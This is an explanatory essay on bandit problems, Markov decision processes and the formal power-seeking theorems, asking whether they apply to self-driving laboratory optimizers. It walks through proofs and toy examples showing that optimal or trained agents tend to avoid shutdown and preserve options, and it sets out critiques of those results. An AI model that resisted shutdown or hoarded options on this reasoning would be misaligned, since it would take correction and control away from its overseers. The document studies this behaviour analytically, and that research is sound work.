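# Bandit problems, sequential decisions and power-seeking in automated laboratories

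## Bandits, sequential decisions and the automated laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that tested chemical compounds and used the measurements to select the next ones. The software in such a laboratory usually has the narrow task of finding the recipe with the best measured result before time or materials run out.

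Decision theory has a standard model for tasks roughly like this, the bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among the same options without knowing how much reward each gives. The more general Markov decision process covers tasks in which each choice also changes the situation in which the next one is made. The difference matters for the argument in AI safety that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as survival, resources and freedom of action. The mathematical versions of this argument deal with agents whose choices change their situation, so they may not apply to an automated laboratory if its task really is a bandit problem.

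### Bandit problems

Bandit problems are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay differently, and must choose which to play. In Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the chooser has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm $a$ has a probability distribution of payoffs with mean $\mu(a)$, which the chooser does not know. In each round the chooser picks an arm, receives a payoff drawn from its distribution, and learns nothing about the payoffs the other arms would have given. The arms and their distributions stay the same in every round.

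Medical trials were the original application. Suppose a doctor has two drugs for one disease, and the first has cured three patients out of four while the second has cured one out of four. Four patients per drug are too few to be sure which is better. If the doctor gives everyone the first drug from now on, he will never find out if the second is better, but trying the second again will deprive some patients of a cure if it really is worse. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration (choosing in order to learn) and exploitation (choosing what looks best so far).

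The usual measure of how well a chooser handles the trade-off is regret, the gap between what the best arm would have paid on average over all the rounds and what the chosen arms paid on average:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round t. If the two drugs cure 70% and 50% of patients, and the doctor gives the worse one to 20 patients out of 100, the regret is 20 × 0.2, or 4 cures. If a chooser keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, regret grows in proportion to T. Slivkins proves that simple methods do better. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, trying every arm equally often for a while and then committing to the one with the best results keeps expected regret to at most the order of $T^{2/3}$. Dropping each arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough reduces this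 bound to the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

A laboratory usually has a different objective. If a campaign (a series of experiments towards one objective under one budget) ends with a good recipe, it doesn't matter that thirty of its forty mixtures were useless. The task is then to find the best arm. The chooser spends a budget of trials and names one arm at the end, and the loss is the gap between that arm's mean payoff and the highest mean. Exploration is penalised less under this objective, because a low payoff during the trials does not itself add to the loss. The structure of the problem stays the same, in that the arms and their payoff distributions do not depend on which arms the chooser has already tried.

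### From contexts to states

In a contextual bandit, the chooser sees some information, called the context, before each choice. A doctor who knows each patient's age and symptoms, for example, may do best by giving one drug to older patients and another to younger ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the context, and the aim is to learn a good policy instead of one good arm. Choices do not affect later contexts, so the drug the doctor gives today's patient has no influence on who comes in tomorrow.

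A Markov decision process (MDP) adds exactly that kind of influence. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, which includes whatever about the present situation affects later payoffs or later options. The agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The word "Markov" means that the present state and action suffice for predicting what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy here assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

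$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^{2} r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an agent with γ = 0 is myopic and maximizes only the immediate reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.99 the process lasts about a hundred steps on average.

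Suppose recipe A scores 0.6 every time and recipe B scores 0.9. In a bandit problem, an agent that knows this always picks B. Now suppose that B also leaves a residue that ruins the detector, after which no recipe scores anything. The ruined detector is an absorbing state, meaning one the agent cannot leave. Running B is worth 0.9 in total, while running A for ever is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A is worth more whenever γ is above one third, so an agent that gives later rewards that much weight picks A despite its lower score.

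Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, draw the contextual bandit and the MDP as causal diagrams. Only the MDP's diagram has an arrow from the action to the next state. In a bandit, the action affects the current round's payoff but not the distribution of later contexts, payoffs or options. Gazi and colleagues therefore treat the contextual bandit as a one-step MDP that ends when the reward arrives. An ordinary bandit has no context, so its state is constant.

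A problem can still be a bandit if its payoffs change over time, provided they would have changed in the same way whatever the chooser did. Slivkins lists versions in which the payoffs drift randomly from round to round. The choices do change what the chooser knows, and one can treat that knowledge as a state, but it is a state of the chooser's beliefs, and the choices don't change the slot machines themselves.

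### One cycle in an automated laboratory

Bayesian optimization is the most widely used way to pick the next experiment in such laboratories, according to Torresi and Friederich (2025) in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) describe the standard setting in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*. An experimenter sets conditions x (temperatures, volumes, concentrations) and measures a score y, which equals an unknown function f(x) plus noise. The function is a black box, meaning that nobody has a formula for it and the experimenter has to run the experiment at a point to find out its value there.

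Each cycle begins with the list of conditions and scores so far. The software uses this list to fit a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the unknown function that also covers untried recipes. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results. For every candidate x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use the term "unstructured bandit" for a problem without this assumption, where the payoffs of different actions are unrelated. A laboratory could hardly manage without the assumption because the possible recipes are practically endless. With it, the software can use the result from a mixture with 41 microlitres of red dye as good evidence about one with 42.

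A second formula, the acquisition function, then turns prediction and uncertainty into a single number for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest number becomes the next experiment. A popular acquisition function is expected improvement, the average of

$$\max\{0,\; f(x) - y_{\text{best}}\}$$

over the values of f(x) that the surrogate allows, where $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far. Suppose that the best score is 0.70. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.72 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has a predicted score of only 0.65 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The expected improvement of the first comes to about 0.020 and that of the second to about 0.038. So the software selects the recipe that it predicts to be worse, because the second recipe might turn out to be much better and a failure costs nothing on this measure. The robot runs the experiment, an instrument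 measures the result, the new pair of conditions and score joins the list, and the cycle starts again.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, report campaigns that follow this pattern almost exactly. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target sample's absorbance at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres. The four volumes had to add up to 250 microlitres. The optimizer fitted a Gaussian process for each wavelength and used a form of expected improvement to choose the volumes. The robot took a fresh pipette tip, dispensed the liquids into one well of a 96-well plate and mixed them by drawing them up and releasing them. A plate reader then measured the absorbance. Each cycle took about 16 seconds of computing and about four and a half minutes of physical work.

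A campaign consisted of 48 such cycles and ran for about four hours without human intervention. The first 12 mixtures were random, to give the models data to fit, and the optimizer chose the other 36. It reached the first target, to within the reader's measurement error, at the 21st mixture and the second at the 34th. It never reached the third, for which it settled into a narrow range of red mixtures and finished with an error about five times as large as in the first campaign. Qin and colleagues also replaced the optimizer with a language model, Claude Opus 5, which matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. With only one campaign per method and target, these results are weak evidence that either method is better. Both methods, however, did the same job of using past results to choose the next mixture.

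This can be seen as a bandit problem. Each mixture is an arm, closeness to the target is the payoff, and the 48 cycles are the rounds. Each cycle used a fresh tip, and making a dark green mixture did not stop the robot from making a yellow one next. The Gaussian processes in the Bayesian campaigns took only the volumes as input, not the number of clean wells left, the age of the dyes or the order of the earlier experiments. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn, however, that real materials campaigns often depart from the textbook setting, for reasons that include failed syntheses and drifting equipment.

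### Instrumental convergence

The worry about power-seeking began as an informal argument about very capable machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies. The tendencies can arise even if nobody designs the system to seek power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off.

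Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Many people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly anything else they might want to do.

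Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent with a "final goal that extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists later, it can often do something then to make the goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve the particular machine it runs on, so long as something with the same goal continues the work. The argument for protecting goals is similar, since an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to be working toward them in the future.

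In each case the agent does something now that improves what it can do later. The chess program that stays on gets to play the next game. In the language of MDPs, some actions lead to states from which more is attainable, and theorems that came after Bostrom's paper put a part of the thesis into exact form in that language. A bandit problem seems to leave no place for such actions, because every arm is as available after one choice as after any other. Hence an argument that would exempt the laboratory optimizer:

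1. The mathematical results on power-seeking need states that differ in what they make reachable.
2. Black-box experiment optimization has no such states.
3. So these results give no reason to expect power-seeking from black-box experiment optimization.

A working detector and a ruined one differ in the sense the first premise requires, because many results can be reached with a working detector and hardly any with a ruined one. "Black-box experiment optimization" in the second premise covers the dye campaigns and anything else of the same form, where a recipe goes in, a measurement comes out and the next recipe depends on the record. The conclusion does not imply that such an optimizer is safe, since a laboratory can make something poisonous without anyone or anything seeking power. It also does not rule out grounds other than these results for expecting power-seeking.

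Each step of the argument needs its own test. The first premise can be tested by checking what the theorems assume and what they prove. The second depends on what counts as a state and on how actual laboratories run, including what an optimizer learns and what an experiment uses up or leaves behind. The inference to the conclusion must also hold when the laboratory has states but the optimizer's model of it has none.

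## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known theorems about power-seeking come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which went through several versions before it appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They fix the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, then ask what the best policies look like as the reward function varies. If the same action is best for most reward functions, the reason must be the structure of the environment, since the goals have little in common.

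Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or switch itself off. "Off" is an absorbing state, which they call a "terminal state". Going left leads through a corridor to rooms L1 and L2, and going right leads through another corridor to rooms R1 and R2. The agent cannot return to the start. On the right, it can stay in either room indefinitely or move between them. On the left, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must go to L1 at the next step.

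### Visits and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it brings the agent to each state. Let $e_s$ be a list with a 1 for state $s$ and a 0 for every other state. The discounted visit distribution of a policy π that starts from $s$ is

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e_{s_t}\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state after t steps. A visit at step t counts for $\gamma^t$, so the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that stays in R1 for ever has all 10 there. One that starts in R1 and alternates with R2 has about 5.26 in R1 and 4.74 in R2. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding up the results gives the expected return of the policy. The highest return that any policy can get from $s$ under the reward function R is the optimal value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

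The set $F(s)$ contains all the visit distributions available from $s$, so it is an exact list of the agent's options there. $F(\text{off})$ has one member. $F(L1)$ has two, because the agent can stay or alternate. $F(R1)$ has three, because the agent can stay, alternate, or cross to R2 and stay there. Whatever the rewards are, alternating on the right is never strictly better than staying in the better of the two rooms. Such an option is called dominated, and $F_{nd}(s)$ is the set without dominated options.

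They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the optimal value averaged over many reward functions, with two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the sum of the remaining rewards into an average per visit, so the measure stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

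Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can only stay off, so its POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent in R1 will settle in the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. With n rooms to choose from, it would be n/(n + 1). L1 comes in between, with a POWER of

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

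or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only at every other step. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more of it.

The paper also proves that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost no power through a move it can undo at the next step. Large losses require moves that are slow or impossible to undo, such as ruining a laboratory's only detector.

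### A vote among permuted goals

POWER depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, then "off" has the highest POWER of any state. So R1 cannot have more POWER than L1 for every distribution, and the theorems prove only that it does for "most" distributions, in a special sense of "most".

Take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. The resulting functions make up its orbit. Each member of the orbit then votes for whichever of two states has more POWER under it, and ties count for neither side. The statement POWER(s) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(s′) means that s gets at least as many votes as s′ in every orbit:

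$$\left|\{R' : \text{POWER}_{R'}(s) > \text{POWER}_{R'}(s')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{R' : \text{POWER}_{R'}(s) < \text{POWER}_{R'}(s')\}\right|$$

Here R′ ranges over the orbit. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for distributions over reward functions, and the vote works the same way.

For example, 28 reward functions give a reward of 1 in two of the eight states and 0 in the other six. R1 has more POWER under 11 of them, L1 has more under 9, and the other 8 are ties. R1's lead of two comes from the functions that reward L2 and one of the rooms on the right, because the agent can get the reward at every step on the right but only at every other step on the left. So "most" may mean a narrow majority, and in some orbits it means a tie.

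L1 can never win such a vote, because every option at L1 has a copy at R1. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some way of exchanging states in pairs, called φ, turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). In the example, φ exchanges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, so staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. Crossing to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left.

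Now suppose that some reward function R makes s′ more valuable than s. Let φR be the same function after the exchange. Then

$$V^*_{\varphi R}(s) \;\geq\; V^*_R(s') \;>\; V^*_R(s) \;\geq\; V^*_{\varphi R}(s')$$

The first inequality holds because s now offers everything that s′ offered before, with the same rewards. The last holds because s′ now offers only part of what s offered before. So each reward function that favors s′ is matched with a different one that favors s.

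### From open options to shutdown

Proposition 6.6 of the paper applies this reasoning to states. If rewards are bounded and F(s) contains a copy of $F_{nd}(s')$, then POWER(s, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(s′, γ) at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If each set contains a copy of the other, each state has the greater POWER equally often within every orbit.

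Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Let $F_a$ be the visit distributions still available if the agent takes action a in state s, and suppose that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. The proposition has two parts with separate conditions. If the agent cannot get back to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions. And if the only way from s to the states behind the two actions is to take one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then

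$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$$

where P is the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Going right and going left in the example meet both conditions, so going right is optimal for most reward functions. The authors also mention a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase at once removes options and adds none, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

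These propositions cover every discount rate, but they need an exact symmetry that switching off lacks even in the small example. The agent must pass through a corridor to reach any of the rooms, but it can go directly from the start to "off", so no exchange of states makes the route to "off" a copy of a route to a room. If the reward is 1 everywhere except in the two corridors, where it is 0, this difference makes switching off the best choice at any γ between 0 and 1.

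The result about shutdown therefore concerns γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step in the long run and a single step in a corridor makes no difference. What matters then is the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run:

$$\text{RSD}(s) = \left\{\lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\right\}$$

RSD stands for "recurrent state distributions", and the set has one member for each long-run pattern that some policy π can produce from s. A state in which the agent can stay forever is a 1-cycle. The example has four 1-cycles (off, L1, R1 and R2), and alternating on either side gives two more long-run patterns.

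Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such patterns, A and B. Suppose that A contains a copy of B, and that the patterns in A and B share no states with the non-dominated patterns outside them. Then

$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(A, \text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_{\mathcal{D}}(B, \text{average})$$

where P is now the probability that some pattern in the set has the highest average reward. The reverse is false if A has a non-dominated pattern beyond the copy. Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle, x. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle, then

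$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{RSD}(s) \setminus \{e_x\}, \text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_{\mathcal{D}}(\{e_x\}, \text{average})$$

In words, ending up somewhere other than x is optimal for most reward functions. If there is a third 1-cycle, the reverse is false.

Let x be "off", and consider the eight reward functions that each give a reward of 1 in a single state. Four of them make it best to end up in one of the rooms, and only one makes it best to be off. The other three reward the start or a corridor, where the agent cannot stay, so under them all outcomes are equally good in the long run.

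The corollary restricts where the agent ends up, but not which states it passes through. A robot may have good reason to cross the middle of a room even if that would be a poor place to stay. An agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, however, so if the best long-run pattern lies elsewhere, the agent has to avoid being switched off altogether. Turner and colleagues use this argument to get from the corollary to shutdown avoidance. In their Pac-Man example, going left means being killed by a ghost, while thousands of long-run patterns are available in the other directions. Going left is therefore the wrong move for most reward functions, nearly all of which are unrelated to the game's score.

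The size of the majority depends on how much the agent can do while it stays on. In a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner shows that if the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. With three places to stay besides "off", that fraction is at least three quarters, and with 9,999 it is at least 99.99%.

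The optimal action does not always lead to the state with more POWER, so these results are not true by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. In an example from an appendix to the original paper, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, and every long-run pattern worth having from the second state is also available from the first. Yet moving to the second state is optimal with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the first, because the first state is a detour for most goals.

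### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Rewards belong to states, so exchanging states also exchanges their rewards. The environment must also contain the required symmetries, which irregular randomness can break because a copy has to match the original's probabilities too. The shutdown result also needs γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists at values close to 1, but Turner and colleagues leave open whether the result about optimal behaviour also holds at those values.

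The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, even though it may be unable to find one. There is a policy of buying the winning lottery ticket, for example, but it would be odd to say that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. An appendix therefore defines a version of POWER relative to the policies that an agent can find. Under this definition, an agent may gain more from a state with a few options it knows about than from one with many it would never discover. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumptions of optimality and full observation. It shows that similar tendencies arise whenever a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that permuting its goal parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

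Using the theorems to make predictions requires a further assumption, because "most" counts every member of an orbit equally, however unlikely it is that anybody would build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues point this out, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Turner has since become more critical. In a May 2023 note at the top of the follow-up post, Turner calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the post treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, Turner writes, reward mostly supplies the signal for updating a network during training, and the resulting policy is not optimal for anything in particular.

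### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address part of this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, which can be written as a reward function but may differ from the reward its designers used. Training ensures only that the goal fits the agent's behaviour in the states it visited. The reward functions that meet this condition form the training-compatible goal set.

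They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Now put a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and suppose that neither choice leads back to any state it saw in training. Training then puts no limits on the rewards of the states ahead, so one can permute them and stay within the compatible set. Let x be a state ahead that the agent can keep returning to, and let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to x. V is greater than 1 if γ is high enough. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, so if shutdown is optimal, then

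$$r(\text{off}) \;\geq\; V \cdot r(x) \;>\; r(x)$$

Exchanging the two rewards makes carrying on worth at least V · r(off) and shutting down worth only r(x), so the agent carries on. If n states can serve as x, each compatible goal that favours shutdown is matched by n different ones that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% when n = 9.

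Part of this result comes from counting the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose that γ = 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 1, and the agent can immediately enter a state x that gives 0.2 per step and stay there forever. Staying in x is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent avoids shutdown even though "off" has five times the reward of x. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent would receive the reward for "off" at every step, so shutting down would be worth 10.

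The more doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with equal probability for each. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplification, and also list non-negative rewards, a high γ and the complete break between old and new states as assumptions they would like to see relaxed. A real network applies what it learned to new situations that resemble the old ones, so the rewards it assigns there are unlikely to be a random permutation. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to the goal its designers intended.

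### From permutations to predictions

People disagree about how much these theorems imply about actual systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that it does little to support the fear of an existential catastrophe.

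One of Thorstad's objections is that the argument moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it, which does not follow. Money would help Thorstad with most things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal policies will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad also points out that an agent with a lot of POWER is merely in a good position to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes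 that the informal argument needs strong extra premises before it supports catastrophic resistance to shutdown.

I think it is fair to say that this objection succeeds against the inference to catastrophe.

It is much weaker against the modest claim that many agents have some reason to avoid losing the means to act, which is the claim at issue for a laboratory optimizer.

Thorstad's other main objection, which also applies to the modest claim, is that permutations are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent in the eight-state example values being off at 3, the two rooms on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will switch itself off. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will go right instead, and many other swaps also make it stay on. But the values the agent would have after a swap play no part in its decision.

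The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other value functions, and Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There is a permutation that exchanges the two numbers, but it does not follow that a slightly different upbringing would have given him those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, and hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. This also tells against the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's model, since a person can have settled values about crimes that never came up in childhood. In an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made a related complaint about designers: theorems that assume almost nothing about them can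 show at most that they need to use some judgment. (A separate objection, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, turns on how one counts states.)

The best reply so far, in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), answers that earlier version. Tarsney treats the permutations as a description of what an observer doesn't know. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to think that it prefers one outcome to another, so we should consider any assignment of utilities to outcomes exactly as likely as its permutations. The number of permutations is then relevant to what we should predict, even though it has no influence on the agent.

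Tarsney also avoids MDPs and discounted rewards. His agents move through a finite decision tree, and each strategy gives them a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first branch also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whichever outcomes it prefers, the agent will choose the first branch with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a dead agent has only one lottery and a living agent could get much the same one by doing nothing.

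Tarsney proves a limit to this approach as well. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally does better on the first branch, where it can rule out the bad one. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest does better on the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which branch offers more of the power that agents tend to want. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts most where an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, and less where every choice closes off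 some options and opens others.

He does not claim that the goals of actual AI agents are anything close to random, so his reply does not answer Thorstad's doubt about real systems. Counting permutations is less informative the more we know about the goal. The designers of the dye-mixing optimizer wrote its objective down as a formula, so we can calculate directly whether that objective makes a working instrument worth protecting, as with the residue that ruins the detector.

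## Power in a problem without state

In a laboratory with only three recipes, we can work out everything by hand. The agent begins in a start state, where it can run recipe A, B or C. Each recipe leads to a result state of its own, and the reward of that state is the recipe's score. From any result state the agent can run any of the three recipes next, including the one it has just run. The scores are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows them in advance, as the power-seeking theorems assume. (A real optimizer has to find them out by experiment, which changes the problem.)

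This is a bandit problem written as an MDP. The result state only records which recipe was tried most recently, and it doesn't affect what the agent can do next or how well the recipes score. We can therefore use this laboratory to test the first premise of the argument for exempting laboratory optimizers, which is that the results on power-seeking need states that differ in what the agent can reach from them.

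### Equal and maximal POWER

Suppose the agent has just run A. From now on the best policy is to run the recipe with the highest score at every step, so the optimal value is

$$V^*_R(A,\gamma) = R(A) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max\{R(A), R(B), R(C)\}$$

When we put this into the definition of POWER, only the maximum is left:

$$\text{POWER}(A,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{R(A), R(B), R(C)\}\right] = \frac{3}{4}$$

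The calculation for B, C and the start state is the same, so every state has a POWER of 3/4 at every discount rate.

Each of the three result states has as much POWER as any state could have. In Proposition 5.4, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of a state is at most the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay in any state. The agent never returns to the start state, so we have to apply the proposition to the three result states alone.

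The agent in a bandit problem has all the power that the model contains. Nothing it does can reduce that power, so it has no reason to run a recipe to gain or keep it.

The conclusion doesn't depend on averaging over goals either. If the scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, in any order, every result state has a POWER of 0.8, so any two of these states tie under all six orderings. An older measure called empowerment leads to the same conclusion. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations that the agent can bring about n steps later. Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment because someone has to choose n, and the choice can change the answer. The choice doesn't matter here, because the agent can reach all three results from every state after any number of steps.

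The three recipes rank equally in power, so we can predict that power will play no part in the choice between them. A tie is therefore more informative than having no ranking at all. In Tarsney's choice between two branches, for example, we can't rank the options by power, so a tendency to seek power predicts nothing.

### A recipe with no way back

Now let C be absorbing, perhaps because it ruins the apparatus or is a command to shut down. The agent can still reach C from A and B, but once in C it stays there and collects C's reward at every later step. The POWER of C falls to 1/2, the average of a single reward. The POWER of A and B remains 3/4, since the agent can still reach the best result from either one.

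The table compares the two laboratories. There are six ways to order the three scores, and the last three rows give the share of these orderings for which a recipe is an optimal first move.

| | Any recipe can follow C | C is absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of A and of B | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| POWER of C | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| C optimal as first move, γ below 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C optimal as first move, average reward | all | 1/3 |
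| A optimal as first move, average reward | all | all |

In the third row, perhaps surprisingly, running C now reduces the agent's POWER by a third, but it is the best first move exactly as often as before. This is because an agent that knows the scores goes straight to the best recipe and stays there. If C has the highest score, the agent loses nothing by being stuck there, and if C doesn't, the agent had no reason to run it.

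This is consistent with Proposition 6.9. Its first part holds here, since A leads to at least as much POWER as C for most reward functions. Its second part, about which actions are optimal, doesn't apply. It requires that the agent can reach the states behind A and C only by choosing A or C at the start, and here the agent can also reach them by running B first.

The agent behaves differently in the two laboratories only when it maximizes its long-run average reward. A single experiment then has no effect on the average. In the first laboratory, the agent can start with any recipe and switch to the best one afterwards. In the second, it can start with A or B without lowering its average, whatever the scores are, but C is irreversible, so it can start with C only if C is the best. An agent that is otherwise indifferent between first moves therefore has a reason to avoid C.

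The incentive is much stronger if a ruined laboratory scores nothing. The model above gives the agent C's reward for ever, which makes sense for some kinds of shutdown but not for a broken instrument. Suppose instead that C gives its score once and every later reward is 0. The agent should then run C first only if

$$R(C) > \frac{\max\{R(A), R(B)\}}{1-\gamma}$$

With uniform scores, the probability that an agent will sacrifice the apparatus is (1 − γ)²/3. This is one third at γ = 0, when only the next result counts, but 1 in 300 at γ = 0.9 and 1 in 30,000 at γ = 0.99. Nearly every agent with some patience will protect the apparatus, because losing it means losing later scores.

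### The cost of a reset

Most mishaps in a laboratory fall between these two cases, because somebody or something can put them right after a while. Proposition 5.5, the limit of (c − b)(1 − γ) for moves that the agent can undo at the next step, rests on a simple observation. If the agent is in s′, it can use its next step to get back to s. It receives at least the lowest reward, b, for that step, and from then on it has all the options that s offers:

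$$\text{POWER}(s',\gamma) \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)$$

Since the POWER of s is at most the highest reward, c, the limit follows.

Turner and colleagues do not give a version for longer resets, but one follows if we apply their inequality k times. Suppose the agent needs k steps to get from either state to the other, again with certainty. Then

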